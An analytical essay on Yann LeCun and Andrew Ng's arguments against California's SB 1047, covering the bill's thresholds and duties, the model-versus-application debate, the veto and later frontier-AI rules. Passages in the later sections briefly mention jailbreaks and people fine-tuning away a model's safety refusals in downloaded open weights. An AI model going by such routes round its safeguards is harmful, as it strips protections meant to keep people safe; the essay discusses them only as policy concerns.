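# Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng's case against California's SB 1047: regulate AI applications, not models

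## What SB 1047 required, and who LeCun and Ng were in the debate

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of its best-known opponents, argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

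LeCun and Ng's case depends on the distinction between regulating AI models and regulating their applications. Model-level regulation applies to a developer because of the model it trains, regardless of how anyone later uses that model. Application-level regulation applies to a particular product or use, such as a medical device that runs on AI or a deepfake (a fabricated picture or recording of a real person). SB 1047 was model-level regulation, and its main duties began before a developer had trained a model.

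### Foundation models, compute and open weights

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many purposes, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In post-training, they use further examples and human feedback to train it to follow instructions, and they also add safety measures. The finished model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small amount of code to run them.

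Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into this process, usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Compute appeals to legislators as a rough stand-in for capability because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. LeCun and Ng usually call these open-weight models "open source", though that term strictly also covers the training code and data. The most common serious modification is fine-tuning, further training that changes an existing model's behaviour, and it can take far less data than the original training. A June 2024 legislative analysis,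 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), compared two figures for OpenAI's models. Leaked, unconfirmed specifications put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance was that behaviour starts to shift after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, a ratio of 65 million to one.

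### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had released by then, shows where the line fell. Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gave its size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb for this kind of model allows six operations per parameter per token:

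6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta published and is 38% of the limit. To exceed the limit with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

While the legislature was debating the bill in July, the law firm Orrick (2024) found no publicly disclosed model above the compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) reported the same in August. The margin was smaller, however, than some legislators may have thought. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold, but five weeks later Meta published its 38% figure.

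The cost test would have mattered more as compute prices fell, because the effective threshold would have risen without any amendment to the law. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million, or one dollar per 10^18 operations, so that the two tests coincide. If the price halves, 10^26 operations cost $50 million, and only models above 2 × 10^26 operations meet the cost test. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute figure but not the dollar figure, which moved only with inflation. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, lowering the compute figure to 5 × 10^25 would have covered no additional models, since a model of that size would cost only $50 million. The committee anticipated this problem and noted that the legislature might have to revise the cost test itself.

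Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. Otherwise the original developer stayed responsible, because the bill extended a developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of its model. A business that only built a product on somebody else's model was not a developer.

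The final bill's definition of a derivative covers copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheapest fine-tuned copies, which are by far the most numerous. The June version had no such condition, so the drafters probably added it by mistake when they put the $10 million figure into the neighbouring definition. A court might have had to decide what the clause meant.

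### Critical harm and the developer's duties

The duties all referred to "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in two other cases. The first was cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The second was a model acting with limited human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The last and vaguest clause added other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

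In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. Fraud, discrimination and most deepfakes fell outside the definition.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications such as fine-tuning, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted version and send it to the attorney general, who could demand the full one.

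The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly committee reassured open-source programmers that their downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch".

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Once the model was in use, the developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, file an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and, from January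 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law. It requires a developer to take the precautions a sensible developer would take, but not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The bill listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

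The attorney general would have enforced these requirements through civil suits. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap and which would have been much larger than the penalties after a catastrophe. Injunctions did not require harm to have occurred, so the state could in principle have asked a court to block a release.

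Smaller provisions protected whistleblowers, called for plans for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

### From introduction to veto

The bill went through twelve versions between 7 February 2024, when Wiener introduced it, and the final print, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In a message quoted in IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes*, he objected that it did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

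Three stages of the bill's text matter for judging criticisms of it. The early versions relied on a "limited duty exemption", which spared developers most of the duties if they could rule out in advance that their model had a "hazardous capability", roughly the ability to enable what the final text calls critical harm. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers had to assess a model before training it. The Assembly committee also found the exemption confusing and removed it in June.

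MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the first June changes to the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, summarized the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He presented them as answers to complaints from industry, academics and open-source developers.

| | May text | June–July text | August text |
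|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Amended 16 May, passed the Senate 21 May | Amended 5 June, 20 June and 3 July | Amended 19 and 22 August, then passed |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or of similar performance | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same |
| What the developer had to show | To gain the exemption, that it could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" against the danger; no exemption from 20 June | Reasonable care |
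| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The same division, under a new board from 20 June | No division; the board and the Government Operations Agency |
| Outside audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028, under the 20 June text | Compulsory every year from 2026 |

The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false compliance filings and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Calvin's summary also lists the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. The criticism that the bill threatened developers with perjury was accurate in early June but out of date by September.

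### LeCun and Ng

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024 and a professor at New York University. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s, he developed convolutional neural networks, which learned to read handwritten digits and later became the standard tool for recognising images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported SB 1047. LeCun had long argued for publishing model weights, and Meta was the leading American company publishing the weights of frontier models. Meta also had a direct stake in the bill, because a successor to Llama 3.1 405B trained with a little over two and a half times the compute would have crossed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

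He made his case mostly in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The posts are short and often combative, and many are replies to other people, so readers have to piece his position together from several of them.

Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online course company Coursera, led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, and taught machine learning at Stanford to a very large online audience. By 2024 he was running DeepLearning.AI, which sells AI courses, and AI Fund, which creates and invests in start-ups. That April he joined the board of Amazon, one of the cloud companies that the bill would have required to identify large customers. Most start-ups in a portfolio like his would never train a covered model. They build products on models trained by other companies, so SB 1047 would have affected them if it changed which models those companies released, or on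 what terms.

Ng wrote at greater length than LeCun, in his letters in *The Batch*, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter, and in an essay for *TIME* magazine. He wrote the letters while the bill was changing, so each one addresses the version current at the time. In them he also gave the fullest statement of a principle he shared with LeCun, that safety is a property of applications and not of models.

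## Why they wanted rules for applications instead of models

In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France and Germany objected to the duties it would place on companies that build foundation models. Ng agreed with them in a newsletter piece, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). He wrote that he and LeCun both distinguished between a technology, such as a foundation model, and its applications, such as a website that uses the model to offer a chat service or a medical device that uses it to interact with patients. He found the Act thoughtful on software that sorts job applications or predicts crime, but he called its reporting duties for model developers onerous.

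A month later, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he explained to a US Senate forum when a technology becomes an application. While engineers are still testing a system in a datacentre and no customer can use it, he wrote, it is technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application once engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

### The electric motor

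Ng's main analogy, which he used in the Senate statement, a June 2024 letter and *TIME* that August, is the electric motor. A motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when somebody puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The June letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), imagines a law that makes the manufacturer liable whenever anyone uses a motor harmfully. Manufacturers would close or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. A regulator can work out how to make blenders safe by looking at blenders, but nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining only its motor.

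LeCun and Ng argued that a general-purpose technology has many uses, most of them beneficial. Whether a use is harmful depends on details that appear only when somebody has a product and customers in mind, and the technology's maker neither knows nor controls those details. In their view, a law that holds the maker responsible for later uses therefore demands something no maker can deliver, and makers will respond by offering less. LeCun and Ng wanted the law to bind whoever builds or runs the application instead.

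LeCun put it more bluntly in a post on X: "Regulating basic technology will put an end to innovation." The journalist Kelsey Piper quoted the post in *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (2024). LeCun gave no argument for this prediction in the post, and Ng's argument is probably the best reason to believe it. Some politicians also found Ng's argument persuasive. Casey Newton reported in *Kill AI Bill* that eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, partly because they thought developers could not completely control what users do.

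Ng took the underlying principle from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks somebody into opening a harmful attachment or link. The email itself is ordinary and the model doesn't have access to the harmful part, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences should be where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

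Narayanan and Kapoor made a more qualified claim than Ng, who held that safety belongs to applications and not to models at all. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument weaker for accidents. They also allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. And they said that developers should, morally, bear some of the social cost of harmful uses, since developers profit from the beneficial ones. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others in deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His position is fairly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's but further from Ng's.

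### Horsepower and compute

Ng extended the analogy to compute thresholds. He told the Senate that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power an armed drone or machinery in a bioweapons lab. Similarly, a small model can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation, just as a large one can. He was criticising a White House executive order that used training compute to judge risk, a measure SB 1047 later used too. Narayanan and Kapoor thought policymakers had settled on the threshold of 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

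Compute is a crude measure, and it gets cruder over time. A law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The note adds that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, on just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. At those prices, models equivalent to the most advanced of 2024 would soon have fallen below the bill's cost threshold.

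A model's size can also be a poor guide to its performance within a narrow field. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a model trained by its Mythos 5 system had outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller.

A compute threshold can be defended as a way to select which developers must test their models, with the tests then used to identify what is dangerous. This only requires that new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models. Ng's examples, bad medical advice and disinformation, do not contradict this, because small models could already produce both in 2023. A model's strength matters more for the critical harms in SB 1047. The threshold would still have needed regular revision.

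### What Ng proposed instead

Ng supported regulating applications of AI. He told the Senate that medical devices should be safe, that lending software should not discriminate, and that self-driving cars and social media needed rules of their own. In each case, a regulator can define a good outcome. In his *TIME* essay *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he gave two examples to follow. These were the Defiance Act, a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography that the US Senate had passed unanimously that July, and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews.

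Ng also wanted duties to grow with the number of people an application reaches. In his view, a company whose chatbot has 100 million users poses much greater risk than a research project with 100, and it can better afford the paperwork. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration already places stricter requirements on large employers than on small ones. Ng proposed requiring companies with a large reach to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists. He also wanted more money for agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) so that they could estimate how likely particular catastrophes were.

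Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as disinformation or a manipulative companion app. It is a poor guide to the harms in SB 1047, which might need only one capable user. A regulator also learns an application's reach only after release, and may never learn it for a model that people download and run privately. Reach, like horsepower, measures size, not purpose. A general chatbot with 100 million users has no single purpose for a regulator to examine, so Ng's scheme regulates it much as a model-level law would, because the company is large and its product can do many things.

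### Where the motor analogy fails

The motor law that Ng imagined is much harsher than SB 1047. It makes the manufacturer liable for any harmful use, however careful the manufacturer was, while the final bill required only reasonable care against critical harms. Ng's complaint that no developer could meet the bill's requirements was stronger in June, when his letter addressed an earlier and stricter text. But on 29 August, a week after legislators had finished softening the bill, he was still arguing in *TIME* that no provider can guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology, although the bill no longer required anything like a guarantee.

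Part of Ng's worry still applied after the amendments, because the final bill kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. He pointed out that nobody had a reliable defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), even for closed models. A developer with imperfect safeguards would have had to guess whether a court would call the remaining risk unreasonable. Motor manufacturers have to guess too, but they have many decades of court decisions to guide them.

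Existing law may already have put AI developers in much the same position. Piper (2024) reported that Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replied to Ng that anyone who fails to take reasonable precautions against enabling mass harm already has "a ton of liability exposure". Wiener told Piper in a July interview that an engine maker can be sued when a negligent design contributes to a crash. He added that anyone harmed can bring an ordinary negligence claim, while only the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047. So motor makers are already subject to a milder version of the law Ng imagined, and products that use motors, such as blenders, are still sold.

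It is less clear how a court would treat an AI developer. Piper asked whether an AI assistant is more like a car or a search engine. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, largely protects search engines from liability for what they display. If an AI assistant is more like a search engine, SB 1047 would have created a substantial new liability, and Ng's objection is stronger.

Governments also regulate some general-purpose inputs before anyone uses them. Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, answered Ng with the example of explosives, which have many legitimate uses. The law sets rules for how companies make them, whom they sell them to and what they must report. Ng could fairly reply that explosives are a short step from harm and that most AI models are not. Steam boilers are closer to his example of a motor. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts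 how the Steamboat Act of 1852 made inspectors test boilers under water pressure and restricted the materials used to build them. Congress was regulating a component, but only in one application, steamboats. Steamboats also needed rules for how the machinery was used. The Act did not ban racing, and in 1871 Congress gave inspectors power over overcrowding.

A motor also provides only motion, so a bomb-maker has to get the expertise elsewhere. A capable model might provide some of it, and the model's developer may not know in advance how much.

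### The case for rules on developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued for safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcing them on developers of the most capable models. Its first argument was that developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Tests miss some abilities, and users discover new ones after release. A law on one kind of application, such as medical devices, would not examine an ability that nobody had yet built into a product.

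Ng's proposals partly address this point. NIST could study the routes to a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted independent experts to probe new models and give early warning of what attackers could do with them. OpenAI's own testers missed many of GPT-4's capabilities before release, which is also a reason to doubt how much compulsory testing would achieve. But outside experts can only give early warning if they have early access to the model, and if developers refuse, the government has to regulate models by requiring that access.

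Anderljung and colleagues also argued that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is deployed. Ng agreed, but concluded that society should rely on defences elsewhere when a model's safeguards fail. Whether that works depends on the harm. An email scanner can stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it. A would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the pathogen, and Ng told the Senate that most of the biologists he had asked thought getting these would remain hard even with AI. If models make it much easier, the other defences have to improve at the same pace, and the people running them may not know this.

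The paper's remaining concern was proliferation, the spread of copies after a developer publishes a model or somebody steals it. Ng replied that when AI makes software flaws easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender", who can fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. That judgement has held up badly, since Anthropic warned in May 2026 that its Mythos model had rapidly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to Sherwood News. The company limited the full model to trusted partners. Ng could say that this gave defenders the advantage, but they got it because Anthropic had kept control of the model and could choose who used it first.

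### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's latest release is a good test of the claim that safety is not a property of models. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a weaker model usually answers the questions that Fable's safeguards flag.

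This fits Ng's view quite well. An inspector who examined only the shared model could not tell how dangerous either product was, because the risk depends on who is using the model and what surrounds it. The application process for Mythos also supplies the information Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks about who the user is and what the work is for.

But Anthropic added the safeguards because of the model's abilities, which the company says people could misuse to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or bioweapons. The developer had to discover this before release, which a business that later built a product on Fable could not have done. A thief who copied the model would have its abilities without Fable's safeguards or the checks on Mythos users, so the developer must also be responsible for securing it.

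The example also shows a gap in Ng's argument. Even if safety depends on deployment, that is not enough reason for the law to exempt developers, who often control the deployment. Under SB 1047, filters and restricted access could have counted as reasonable care, because the bill did not require developers to build every safeguard into the model itself.

Deployment safeguards can fail. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Sherwood News reported that officials had cited a possible jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and later restored access.

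### What Newsom took from the argument

Newsom's reasons for the veto overlapped with Ng's objections to the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill didn't account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The second complaint is doubtful, because a business that used a covered model for a basic task would have had no obligations under the bill. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI, which is close to what Ng wanted.

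Newsom also wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Ng would agree that size is a poor guide to danger, but this criticism could support covering more models, which he would not want. Newsom added that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

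Ng left those passages out of his letter on the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, which opened with "We won!" and quoted only Newsom's calls for evidence-based regulation. Some of the bill's supporters doubted Newsom's stated reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe for a moment that Newsom thought the bill too narrow, and pointed to heavy lobbying.

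### The rules that followed

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom Ng had thanked for helping to defeat SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025. A California State Senate press release then presented Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it that September. Other governments also adopted rules for developers.

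| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 |
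| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation for all; risk assessment, security and incident reports for the most capable | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies that agreed to it | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

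All four apply to developers regardless of how their models are later used, so legislators did not accept that the law should not regulate models. The EU's rules also regulate applications by level of risk, and the final Act kept the duties for model developers that Ng had called onerous. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, low enough to include Llama 3.1 405B.

The American rules are much lighter than SB 1047, though. SB 53 mostly requires large companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents. It has no duty of reasonable care against critical harm and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. TechCrunch's *Why California's SB 53 might provide a meaningful check* (2025) called it narrower than SB 1047 because it focuses on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Ng had asked the Senate in 2023 for transparency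 from the largest companies and lighter treatment for small ones. SB 53 does some of both, although it measures size by revenue and compute rather than by number of users, as he would have done.

The White House accord relies on companies' promises, whereas SB 1047 would have made outside audits compulsory. On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

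States have continued to legislate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, on transparency and accountability for the largest models, in 2026. It also describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, and a dispute over whether a national standard should replace the states' own rules.

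## How they said the bill would harm open models

Ng's motor analogy applied to all AI developers, but he expected open-source developers to suffer most. He explained why in a July 2024 letter in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, an issue of *The Batch*.

### From vague duties to fewer releases

Ng first objected to the bill's wording. A developer would have to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms its model might reasonably cause, although leading researchers weren't sure what those harms were. It would also have to protect the model in ways "appropriate" to the risks, although researchers disagreed about what was appropriate, and then certify under penalty of perjury that it had complied. Ng expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and consultants, and others to stop releasing their most advanced work.

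Developers would also have to worry about a trial years later. Ng imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards they honestly consider reasonable. Opinions about AI then change, and an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were unreasonable.

Ng thought the Frontier Model Division, the state office the bill would have created, would make the harm worse. It could charge developers fees and change the compute threshold at which the law covered a fine-tuned model, so even a small team might need an auditor. Companies hostile to open source could lobby the division's five-member board for rules that raised everyone's costs. Many open-source contributors have no revenue to pay lobbyists, auditors and lawyers, so Ng concluded that the law would lock them out.

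In a post on 12 July, LeCun praised Ng's argument and added that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (reproduced in Hetzner (2024), *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes him as warning that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", because start-ups and academic researchers depend on open models. His concern differed slightly from Ng's worry about contributors who could not afford to comply, since he had in mind people who would have nothing to comply with but would lose the models that companies like Meta had been giving them.

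LeCun's version of the argument is harder to answer than Ng's. Lovely replied to the critics that the bill applied only to models costing at least $100 million. This is a good reply to Ng, because volunteers who can't afford a lawyer can't afford $100 million of compute either, and the bill could have reached them only through its rules on fine-tuning. But a start-up can lose its supply of models even if the law doesn't cover it, so the reply doesn't address LeCun's argument. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of the bill, had already made this point about the first draft in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He argued that permission to modify open models is not worth much if nobody can practically publish new foundation models to modify.

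"Just die" was still an exaggeration. The bill would not have applied to models already published, including Llama 3.1 and many smaller ones, or to new models below its thresholds. At worst, start-ups would have had to use weaker open models or pay for access to closed ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill, told Lovely that, contrary to critics' predictions, it would not stifle progress.

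### What changed between July and August

Wiener had answered most of these objections before Ng published his letter. He addressed his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), dated 1 July, to a start-up accelerator and a venture capital firm that were campaigning against the bill.

| Objection | Text when Ng wrote | Wiener's reply | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
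| Perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Perjury means a deliberate lie, not a mistaken prediction | No perjury penalty; ordinary law on false documents |
| Frontier Model Division | Could charge fees and, from 2027, change the compute thresholds | The board would include an open-source representative | No division and no fees; an existing agency could change the compute thresholds |
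| Vague standard | "Reasonable assurance", which did not mean full or practical certainty | Critics should suggest clearer wording | Reasonable care |
| Shutdown | "A covered model", and any derivatives the developer controlled | It never applied to copies outside the developer's control | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled |
| Fine-tuning | Duties began at 3 × 10^25 operations, which the division could lower from 2027 | Only "massive amounts of compute" counted | The fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million |

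Ng seems to have known that perjury requires intent, because he suggested relying on expert advice to show that one had not meant to lie. He complained that the fear of prosecution would cost money. That is fair, but the people exposed to it were executives, since the July text required the signature of a chief technology officer or someone more senior at a company that had trained a covered model. The signer did not have to promise that the model was safe, because the certificate had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's precautions would prove insufficient. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that perjury convictions are rare and that removing the penalty might not make much difference.

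Ng had a better case against the Frontier Model Division. Under the July version of the bill, compute alone determined whether someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer. The division could have lowered the compute threshold, and there was no minimum cost to protect small teams. Ng went too far when he wrote that the division could lower the threshold "arbitrarily". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, any new threshold had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and the fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Some people sympathetic to the bill were also uneasy. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcast host who supported the final version, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that he had at one point been inclined to withdraw his tentative support because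 a misguided board could have done more harm than good.

The new $10 million floor for fine-tuning would have had no immediate effect. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone who reached the compute threshold had already spent three times the floor. The floor was meant to limit what regulators could do later. No matter how far the agency lowered the compute threshold, nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning could count as a developer. Calvin listed a related change for open models, which are often modified by several people in turn. A person had to do the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves, so a hobbyist could not acquire duties by adding a little training to a model that others had already modified heavily. Together, these changes removed the way the law might have applied to Ng's small teams.

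The new standard of care did less to address his worry about juries. Brookings judged that "reasonable assurance" was probably the stricter test, while "reasonable care" has hundreds of years of precedent. But Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, acknowledged on Labenz's podcast that the meaning of reasonable care for a frontier developer "is unclear". Courts judge negligence by what people could have foreseen at the time, which gives some protection against hindsight, but some company would still have had to be the first to test the standard in court.

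Ng's letter did not mention the shutdown duty, which other critics thought would destroy open source. Wiener wrote that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. That was not quite right. Brookings pointed out that the July definition limited derivatives to those the developer controlled but also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Legislators fixed this only in August. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought the critics had the problem backwards, because nobody can recall an open model in an emergency and the bill dealt with this by excusing its developer from shutting down the copies.

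Ng misquoted a neighbouring clause. He cited a duty to prevent misuse and unsafe modification of the model and "all covered model derivatives", but put an ellipsis where the July text had "controlled by the developer", so his readers would have thought the duty covered every copy that anyone had downloaded.

In *TIME* on 29 August, Ng accepted that some revisions had made the bill "less bad", naming the dollar thresholds and the removal of criminal perjury. The $100 million threshold was already in the bill in July, and his letter had mentioned it. He didn't mention that the revisions had also removed the Frontier Model Division. He still expected companies to need "armies of lawyers", and he argued that the cost would discourage open releases and so make AI less safe, because academics use open models to find flaws and propose fixes. But a company that can spend $100 million training one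 model can also pay lawyers. After August, the remaining threat to open models was that the few companies able to train a covered model might not publish it.

### Responsibility for other people's changes

One reason they might not was that the final bill extended the developer's duty of care, and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, to derivatives made by other people. Unlike the shutdown duty, neither was limited to copies the developer controlled. At the prices used above, someone could have spent $29 million fine-tuning a covered model without taking over responsibility for the result from its developer. Labenz thought this high threshold might be unfair to Meta.

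In late July 2024, the journalist Timothy B. Lee explained in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* why the bill might matter to Meta's lawyers. Meta trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bombs, but it probably can't stop somebody from downloading a model and training the refusals away. If the law makes Meta responsible for the altered copy, withholding the model may be the only sure way to comply. Lee made much the same argument about truck manufacturers as Ng had about motor manufacturers. He also doubted that Meta could defend itself by showing that its model had helped more people prevent cyberattacks than commit them. He feared a market with powerful closed models and much weaker open ones, because corporate lawyers tend to choose the safest reading of an unclear law.

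The Assembly committee had pointed out in June that the original developer would have to guarantee that a model would stay safe even after fine-tuning that used almost a third as much compute as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible", the committee wrote. Its remedy, letting regulators adjust the threshold, did not solve the underlying problem.

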